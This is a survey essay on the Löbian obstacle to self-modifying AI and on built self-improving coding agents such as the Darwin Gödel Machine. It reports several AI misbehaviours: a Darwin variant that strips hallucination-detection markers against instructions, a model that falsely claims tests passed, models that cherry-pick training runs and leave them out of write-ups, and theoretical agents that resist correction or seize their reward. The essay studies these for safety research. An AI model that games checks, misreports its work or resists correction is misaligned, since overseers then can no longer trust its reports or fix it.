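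Fallenstein and Soares point out that this chain of approvals is finite. The T₄ agent can approve a T₃ agent, and so on down to the fifth successor, which uses plain ZFC and cannot approve another agent in this way. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. The original agent and its first four successors can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, because their axioms imply that ZFC is consistent, but the fifth successor cannot.

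Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites but never an endless chain, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at stage ω, which has the axioms of all the finite levels, can choose any finite level for its successor, but that choice limits how many rewrites can follow. This limit may matter less in practice than in theory, since a designer can write down level 10³⁰ as easily as level 5.

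### A parameter in place of a level

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for endless chains in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors that decide in the same way as it does, and so on without end, like tiles repeating across a floor. The main device replaces the level with a constant κ, whose value the axioms leave open. All the agents use the same theory T, which has an axiom of this form for every statement φ about κ:

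if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Suppose the goal is to avoid accidents. Each agent takes an action only if T proves that it will lead to no accident in the next κ steps, and switches itself off safely if it finds no such action. An agent can then justify handing over to a successor with the same rule:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that there will be no accident in the κ steps after the handover.
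2. If κ > 0, it follows from the axiom that there will be none in the κ − 1 steps after the handover.
3. The handover takes one step, which the agent can check is safe. So there will be no accident in the next κ steps.
4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.

The successor can use the same proof to approve its own successor. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because each use of the axiom lowers κ by one. If T's other axioms are sound, T is also sound for every whole-number value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. When κ is 1, they are true as long as T's theorems are true when κ is 0, which follows from the previous step. The same reasoning applies to each larger value in turn.

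Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that there will never be an accident, but the agents themselves can only conclude that there will be none for κ steps. Whatever value κ has, that guarantee eventually ends. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but writes that "they have a nonstandard flavor".

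### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver starts with a smaller problem. Suppose an agent may take some action once it has established a statement A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the agent's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent can't infer A from this report, because it lacks the principle "if A is provable, then A". It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

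The reasoner's designers could let it act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. But it might prove only that A is either true or provable, which should be enough to act on but isn't covered by this rule. It might also prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. No consistent system with enough arithmetic can always get from the first of these to the second. The system can prove that, for every text g, the statement "g is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. If g is not such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if g is one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could then conclude that no g is a proof of 0 = 1, it would have a proof of its own consistency, which no such system can have.

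Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification of any kind. The rules allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the step back, and they don't assume that every statement either is assertible or is not. With these restrictions, the system can refute "this statement is not assertible" without contradicting itself. It can also prove that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if A would permit an action, so does "A is assertible", which lets the agent act on its assistant's report.

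The system's endorsement of itself is weaker than it looks, though, because all of Weaver's axioms would still hold if every statement were assertible, including 0 = 1. The reason to trust the system is Weaver's separate theorem that if the original axioms are sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. It isn't enough for the original axioms to be consistent, because if we start from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

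A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the agent has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent think but not act. For agents that must act, the paper uses an endless series of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each larger by one than the next. Agent i has to prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κᵢ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that …". The constants can't all be ordinary whole numbers, since whole numbers can't decrease forever. They still cause no contradiction, because a proof can mention only finitely many of them, and those could all be ordinary whole numbers. Weaver doubts that any ordinary solution exists without changing the problem.

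### Weakening the conditions behind Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential statement and three conditions, the last being that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the theorem to knowledge and belief. The standard logics of knowledge keep the last condition and also assume that whatever anyone knows is true, so an agent knows that "if I know A, then A" holds for every A. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, then by Löb's theorem it knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper drops the last condition, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

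Ahrenbach's two logics keep the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true, and add a modest condition on belief. In the stronger logic, an agent believes A only if it does not also believe that it doesn't know A. Löb's theorem no longer follows in either logic.

But self-reference still leads to a contradiction, much like the one Chalmers derived for a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency. Let G be the sentence "I do not know G". If I knew G, it would be true, so I would not know it. I therefore do not know G, which proves G. But both logics have a rule that agents know every theorem, so I would also know G.

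This argument does not use the condition that Ahrenbach dropped. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Koellner's idealised mind avoids the contradiction because its language cannot express G, but Ahrenbach insists that human-like agents can form such sentences. The contradiction comes from the part about knowledge, so a logic of belief alone might remain consistent, since beliefs can be false. That would still not help an agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic, because it can check its own proofs and so meets the third condition whatever its designers intend.

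### The procrastination paradox

A remedy can also make an agent too trusting. In Fallenstein and Soares's example of what they call the procrastination paradox, an agent never presses its button because it can always argue that it will do so later. The paradox also arises between different agents.

Suppose there is an endless series of theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Agent 1 uses the first theory, its successor uses the second, and so on. Each agent wants somebody to eventually press a button. It may leave the button to its successor if it can prove that somebody will press it. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Agent 1 trusts such proofs, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

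Every agent has then proved something false, so the theories are not sound. Therefore, no infinite sequence of sound theories can have each theory prove that the next is sound. The finite chain that starts at T₅ avoids this problem but delays the press. The original agent and four successors don't press the button, and the fifth successor presses it because it can't complete the argument. With the parameter κ, an agent that waited would have to prove something like "somebody will press the button within κ steps". It can't prove this for κ = 0, so it presses immediately.

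An endless line of reasoners can each partly trust the next. In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right whenever it proves that some checkable condition holds at every time. "The AI never destroys the world" is a claim of this kind if a program can check whether the world has survived up to a given time. "Somebody will press the button at some time" is not, so the trust doesn't extend to it and the procrastination paradox doesn't arise.

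Fallenstein and Soares extended this from avoiding disasters to comparing utilities. They assume that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, that later rewards count for less, and that the total is finite. An agent wants to show that a new plan is worth at least as much as the default. This is equivalent to a claim about every pair of times T and T′:

- the new plan's rewards up to T, plus the most that anyone could earn after T, are at least as great as the default's rewards up to T′

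If the new plan were worse by 0.1, comparing the plans far enough ahead would reveal it, because hardly any possible reward would remain after that point. The agent can therefore trust its successors' proofs about utility and keep approving rewrites indefinitely.

This result doesn't solve the problem for the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is *better* than keeping its present code. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its searcher might happen to find a "proof" that justified switching to the best possible program, and keeping the present code would then lead to the best possible outcome. So the machine can't prove that a rewrite would do better, except in cases like the lever that always gives the maximum reward, where even the best program would come too late.

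### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's proof repeatedly infers B from A and "A implies B". If an agent assigns each premise a probability of 90%, B is guaranteed a probability of only 80%, so the proof no longer works. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way for a reasoner to know its own probabilities, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let P assign a probability to every statement in a language that includes a symbol for P itself. Their reflection scheme requires, for every statement A and all fractions a and b:

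if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

The reasoner is thus certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but it need not know any of them exactly. This inexactness is enough to avoid the contradiction behind Tarski's theorem. Let G be the statement "P(G) is less than 0.5".

- If P(G) were less than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
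- If P(G) were more than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5, but not which side it is on. It can consistently give G a probability of 0.5.

If the reasoner knew that P(G) was exactly 0.5, it would know that G was false, and the contradiction would return.

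The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists. No program can compute P, since it gives every theorem a probability of 1. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that P also doesn't prevent procrastination. This may be partly because the rules allow a reasoner to be certain that somebody will press the button while giving zero probability to its being pressed at any particular step. Gaifman's condition on general claims would rule out such beliefs, but no program's beliefs can converge to ones that meet it. Logical inductors are computable and do trust their own later probabilities, but only in the long run.

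### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot work out the successor's decisions in advance, so it has to base its trust on how the successor makes them. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. Programmers who write a chess program that plays better than they do are in the same position. They can be confident that it will beat them even though they can't predict its every move, which would require them to play as well as it does.

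An ideal agent with unlimited computation doesn't have this difficulty. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents that choose, at every step, both an action and how they will decide at the next step. They compared three ways of judging a change in how an agent decides.

| Agent | How it judges a change to itself | What can go wrong |
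|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | It gives itself goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, as if its later behaviour would not change | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goals, with its changed behaviour taken into account | It resists changes that its designers want |

One example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command to replace its goals with a function that always returns the highest score. The hedonistic agent does this and loses interest in chess, while the realistic agent keeps its goals because it sees that it would win fewer games if it changed them.

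Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later will also be optimal by its original goals. A new policy that would do worse after some observation the agent considers possible has a lower expected value than the old one, so a perfect optimiser would not choose it. The agent could still make changes that preserve performance, such as a rewrite that does the same thing faster.

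Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to the proof, because the proof assumes an agent that evaluates every policy correctly and knows what every modification does. Such an agent preserves bad goals as well as good ones, so it will resist correction if the designers made a mistake in its original goals. It may even remove its own habit of exploring, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects.

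### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent starts with a choice whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. The largest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). By step t, self-modification may have led to a policy whose expected loss from then on is as high as

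min( ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ) )

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent's total reward can be at most 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 steps, and the full 10 after 66 steps. It grows because the agent values later rewards less, and a reward 66 steps away is worth only about a thousandth as much to it as a reward now. If a successor behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then as badly as possible, the agent loses less than 0.01 at today's values, so it may accept that successor. With γ at 0.99, the possible loss would take a little over 900 steps to reach its maximum.

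Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that always make the best choice by their own standards but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. Such an agent never makes a change that it thinks would be worse. For γ = 0.9, the limits on the loss are:

| Error | Limit at the start | Limit after 66 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best total | 0.01 | 10 |
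| Goals that misjudge each step's reward by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs whose probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An agent that discounts the future heavily because it cares little about later outcomes has lost almost nothing, even in the first row. The result is worrying if its designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning easier. But this is a worst case in which the agent's errors fall in the most harmful places, and the model leaves out any people who might notice the decline and correct it.

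### Recent results on tiling

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

In the standard example, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

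It is easy to prove that an agent can trust its successor if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. As long as the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, and not on how it came to behave that way, rewriting itself can't achieve more than choosing the best responses directly. But this agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict.

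An agent that chooses each response when the situation arises is a harder case, because its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

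Demski and colleagues rule out such failures by assumption and prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only what rule it will follow later, not what it will do. The theorem covers only modifications that each change one response. It also requires the agent either to estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice, or to overestimate that value. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

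Demski and colleagues describe these results as sketches. Ideally, they would start from logical inductors, which can be uncertain about their own computations. But a logical inductor's early beliefs may be nonsense, and an updateless agent that used them to work out what it would have committed to at the start would get a nearly arbitrary answer. It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that learns just by thinking. They conjecture that a few extra conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

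A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about judging future choices. If the agent's estimates may be wrong by up to ε, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. The error does not grow through the proof, unlike the error in the worst case of Tětek and colleagues. The paper also argues that for an agent that learns from experience, the average preference for modification tends to zero.

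This argument needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or a commitment to try every combination of actions infinitely often. In the second case, each combination must also have a fixed average reward. Even then, an average that tends to zero doesn't rule out a strong preference at one step, and a single irreversible rewrite could do lasting harm. The proof also relies on the agent and its successor sharing one set of probabilities. Whether a similar result holds for a successor that forms its own beliefs is an open question.

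## Programs that modify themselves: what has been built and measured

Several groups have built programs that rewrite parts of their own code, but nobody has built the agents that the theorems about trusted successors describe. The existing programs differ mainly in the check a change must pass before the program keeps it. Most rely on tests, and a few require a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

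Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's demand for proof because they think most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their machine starts with a single coding agent. This consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small amount of Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Only the Python code changes. Each round goes roughly like this:

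1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive.

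A new agent can therefore enter the archive even if it is worse than its parent. Its score only affects how often it becomes a parent itself. An agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and the machine picks parents with probabilities proportional to their weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as one that solves 20% and has none.

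Keeping weak agents turned out to be useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected both. Schmidhuber's machine could also accept a temporary setback, because its target theorem covers all later rewards, but it would first have to prove that the later gain was coming.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the agent were fairly mundane. One let it replace part of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and another had it make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

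Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the machine with a part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The machine keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

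The third row is the most informative about self-improvement because the agents in that version improve while the program that modifies them stays fixed. The full version scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, which suggests that better coding agents are also better at rewriting coding agents. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the third-row version. The extra money probably doesn't explain the gap, since the cheaper version made most of its gains early and then levelled off.

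Some of the gains were narrower than the headline figures suggest. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% on the full set, so it had presumably benefited from luck or adapted to those tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent solved 19%. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the Polyglot agent from o3-mini, the model it had evolved with, to either of two Claude models, it beat the original agent by little more than one percentage point. This seems to be mainly evidence that many of the improvements made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

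### Mistakes that the machine can undo

Tests gave no assurance that any particular rewrite was safe. On SWE-bench, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code, and the rest had lost the ability needed for further self-modification. This did little harm because the parent was still in the archive. A Gödel machine may overwrite everything when it switches to a new program, so certainty beforehand is much more important.

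The Darwin machine can tolerate mistakes because a fixed program outside the agents stores the archive, picks the parents and runs the tests. The agents cannot change that program or the language models. The machine avoids the halting problem by stopping any agent that exceeds a time limit, so nobody has to work out whether an arbitrary rewrite will halt. o1 is also told that the agents' code should not contain a certain kind of endless loop.

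Rewrites that exploit the test are harder to deal with. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the machine to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote that it had run tests and all had passed when it had run none. The agent's code put special markers around the results of real tool use. When the model made up a result, it tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program searched the model's own text for them.

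One variant reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still make up results, but the checking program could no longer detect them. Another variant scored 1.67 without cheating. It came from a line of agents that tried remedies such as deleting made-up results from the output. The agents could not see the checking program while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of gaming was more common when agents could see it.

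Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. The first variant did score 2.0, and a formal proof that it would do so could have been valid. The problem was that the score didn't measure what the researchers cared about.

### Judging a variant by its descendants

The Darwin machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a high score is a good starting point for further improvements. Wang and colleagues found that this is often wrong. Their Huxley–Gödel Machine rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 45%. If they have equally many working children, the Darwin machine is more likely to select A for further modification, while the Huxley machine is more likely to select B.

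An agent with few descendants may look good or bad by chance. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley machine allows for this with Thompson sampling. For each agent, the machine draws a random success rate from the range that its family's results make plausible, and then it expands the agent with the highest draw. A family with 2 successes in 4 attempts has a much wider range than one with 60 in 100, so it sometimes gets the higher draw, and the machine then collects more results from it.

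Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this measure could imitate a Gödel machine, which is a good reason to try to estimate it. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, and the machine can only extrapolate from those it has already made and tested. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any actual rewrite is an improvement.

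Both machines keep the procedure for proposing improvements largely fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it editable by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that writes changes into one program. The combined program improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, which was no better than the original Darwin machine. Its advantage is that it also works on tasks other than coding, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code.

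One such task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The new system went from 0% to 71% correct, compared with 63% for a program that people designed. The 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A Darwin machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

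The better evidence comes from moving the change-writing agents to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original change-writer typically produced no improvement. Change-writers that had evolved on predicting acceptances and on a robotics task produced much better graders. They had acquired generally useful techniques, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. So a program can get better at improving programs, at least from a very simple starting point. The language models and the tests remained fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* states that the results don't establish that improvement speeds itself up.

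Making more of the program editable doesn't extend what is computable, because an AI that rewrites itself still counts as a single program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies this point to the Darwin machine, provided the language models and test results it relies on are computable.

### Changes that come with a proof

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tackled the Löbian obstacle in HOL4, a working proof assistant that uses a formal system called higher-order logic (HOL). They added an assumption from set theory, that a certain kind of enormous infinite set exists, which let them construct, inside HOL, a mathematical model in which all of HOL's theorems hold.

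They also had to show that a statement means the same inside the model as outside it. Their software does this for each statement φ that a user supplies, and then derives "if HOL proves φ, then φ". The method is called proof-producing reflection because its output is an ordinary proof. HOL4 checks that proof like any other, so users don't have to trust the new software.

As in the earlier chain of theories that starts from T₀, HOL with the extra assumption can prove that plain HOL is trustworthy, but cannot prove its own trustworthiness. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method with an infinite series of such assumptions, for use in verifying systems that replace themselves. They built a reasoning tool for such systems rather than a program that improved itself.

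*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a running system that does accept changes to itself. Some programming languages have let a program change the rules by which it runs since the 1980s, but it was very hard to prove anything about programs written in them. Amin thinks such languages are worth another try because proof checkers have become practical and language models can write both a change and its proof.

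Three parts of the design matter here:

- **The proposer** suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. It can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.
- **The gate** lets a change through only if the evidence shows that the change satisfies a stated policy.
- **The kernel** is the small, trusted program that checks the evidence. In Amin's main example, the evidence is a proof in Lean and the kernel is Lean's.

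The system is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on, with a gate between each level and the next. A program can request a change to the interpreter that runs it.

The language puts the operation first, so (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) is normally meaningless, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes applying a number mean multiplying by it, so that (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before must still give the same result. The new rule satisfies this, since (+ 1 2) still gives 3, and the gate accepts the rule along with its proof.

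Another proposed change would double every numerical result. Then (+ 1 2) would give 6, so the change is not a conservative extension and no valid proof can show that it is. The kernel rejects it before it can affect the running system.

Programs that worked at the start will keep working no matter how many changes the gate accepts. The Darwin machine offers no such guarantee. But the policy doesn't require a change to be useful, so it would allow a rule that made (2 3 4) equal 25. It would also forbid fixing a bug in the original interpreter that made (+ 1 2) equal 4.

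The system can change its policy, subject to the gate one level up, so it has more freedom over its policy than the Darwin machine has over its tests. The kernel stays fixed, so the system never has to approve a replacement for its own proof checker, a step where Löb's theorem would be an obstacle.

The gate rejected the doubling rule because the required statement was false, so incompleteness played no part. Because of Löb's theorem, the design of the HOL tool relies on an extra assumption, but many set theorists would accept it. A system that had to prove its rewrites *useful* might well be unable to do so from its axioms, but neither of these systems tries to prove usefulness.

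### Finding something worth testing

The coding agents in these experiments never changed their underlying language models, which provide most of their ability. AI systems can do at least some of the work of training language models, however. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague instruction. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large amount of text. Carrying out such training is easier than inventing a better way to do it.

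Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

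On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted them. Keeping the best score can show a gain even when nothing has improved. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the true level. Any system that accepts changes based on test scores has to guard against this, for instance by retesting the selected version on new tasks.

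Neither model was asked for proofs, so a lack of them wasn't what held the models back. They could test whatever they thought of, but they didn't think of anything good enough. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match its results, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

This was one task with one method for comparison, so it can't tell us much about AI research in general. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two case studies and notes that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. The Darwin machine's programming tasks are of this kind.

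The results may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

AI could improve a great deal through small changes, without any brilliant inventions. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, largely through many such changes. If AI systems took over the search for them, progress could speed up, because each improvement would allow more or better systems to look for the next. Genewein and colleagues expect practical obstacles to slow this eventually, as in other finite systems, but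 say nobody knows at what point.

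## How the assumed ideal reasoner shaped research on self-modifying AI

For years, the best-known research on safe self-modification was about agents that act only on proofs, though most programs that rewrite themselves today rely on tests. Much of that research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to full-time mathematical research in 2013. Its researchers used the proof-seeking agent as a simplified model and didn't expect a real AI to work by proving theorems. People disputed the choice of model from the start. The posts, transcripts and grant reports from those years show what each side assumed and what MIRI later gave up, but they can't show who was right about superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

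### Why start with proofs

Yudkowsky gave two reasons in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the paper on tiling agents. One was that errors must not add up. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has the same independent chance of ruining its goals. If that chance is one in a million, the goals will almost certainly not survive. If it is one in a billion, the probability that they survive is about 37%. To raise that probability to 99%, the chance has to be about one in 100 billion, a figure Fallenstein mentions in MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*.

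Nobody could run enough tests to establish a risk that small. Fallenstein adds that tests can't show how a rewrite will turn out once the AI is superintelligent, because nobody can simulate that beforehand. Proofs avoid this problem because if the axioms are true, so is everything they prove, and a billion proofs are together as reliable as the axioms. Fallenstein would prove how the program behaves on an ideal computer and use error correction to deal with hardware failures. Yudkowsky wanted "something-like-proof" only for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals.

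The other reason was that if nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. No computer can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. But someone who couldn't describe that search would be confused about the game and couldn't hope to write a chess program for a real machine. Yudkowsky thought the same might be true of designing an AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself, though he admitted he couldn't be certain the analogy held.

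Chess is a favourable example because real chess programs run a cut-down version of the perfect search. The best program for a slow machine can also be quite different from the best one for a fast machine, as in Russell and Subramanian's example of an agent with three decision rules.

But a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can say exactly what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky thought AIXI had helped in this way, for instance by making clear that such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. The tiling paper likewise showed that its method failed for agents that use probabilities, because new evidence can make a probable statement improbable, while a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns.

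Fallenstein also worried that if researchers waited until they knew how advanced AI would work, they might not have time to finish their research before it arrived. She accepted that starting early could lead to a dead end.

### One model among ten billion

A commenter called Jonah objected to Yudkowsky's post, saying there were too many possible kinds of AI for work on one of them to matter. Jonah argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions based on which scoring wins games. To justify the research, Jonah said, Yudkowsky would have to show that his model was not just one of perhaps 10¹⁰ equally likely models.

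Jonah expected engineers to find the first general AI by experiment, with results that ruled out a huge number of designs at once, as when bridge builders learn that a certain material is too weak. His best guess was that the AI would be a system of many interacting modules without a mathematically defined goal. He thought safety research would be much easier once the design was clearer.

Yudkowsky answered that ideas from one research program carry over to others, whereas a wrong guess at a password is worthless. He added that if Jonah's argument were right, nobody could have learned anything from 60 years of work on AI. He would even have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another that kept the same basic values, because it would approach the problem in a new way.

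This is a good answer to the claim that a model has to be exactly right to be useful, but it doesn't show that this model's lessons apply elsewhere. An agent that never relies on general proofs about its successors may never encounter the Löbian obstacle. Jonah also seems to have been right about the role of experiment.

MIRI's staff didn't really disagree with him about that. In an October 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Yudkowsky thought nobody would be able to make such a system safe afterwards, so its builders would have to design for safety from the beginning.

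### Whether ordinary confidence would do

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that an AI needed proofs to stop its risks from adding up. He suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein explained the idea with a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's condition and falls permanently to 0 in a catastrophe.

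Suppose a rewrite can raise or lower X but never lowers its expected value. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value is still at least 0.99 after any number of rewrites. Since X can't be more than 1, the probability that it is still above 0 must be at least 99%. Each rewrite can carry some risk as long as the possible gains offset it on average.

Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it didn't explain how to measure X or how to keep its expected value from falling. Steinhardt replied that the restatement suggested the AI should take a risk only when it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks. Another commenter pointed out that if the chance of failure were 1% at the first rewrite, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total would stay below 2%. That would be enough, but someone would have to explain why the risks would shrink so fast.

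Steinhardt also took part in the October conversation, along with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who later headed the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky said there that he trusted statistics as long as the next case came from the same source as earlier ones. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would expect the next draw to succeed. But he argued that becoming superintelligent would change many things that had never varied in any test.

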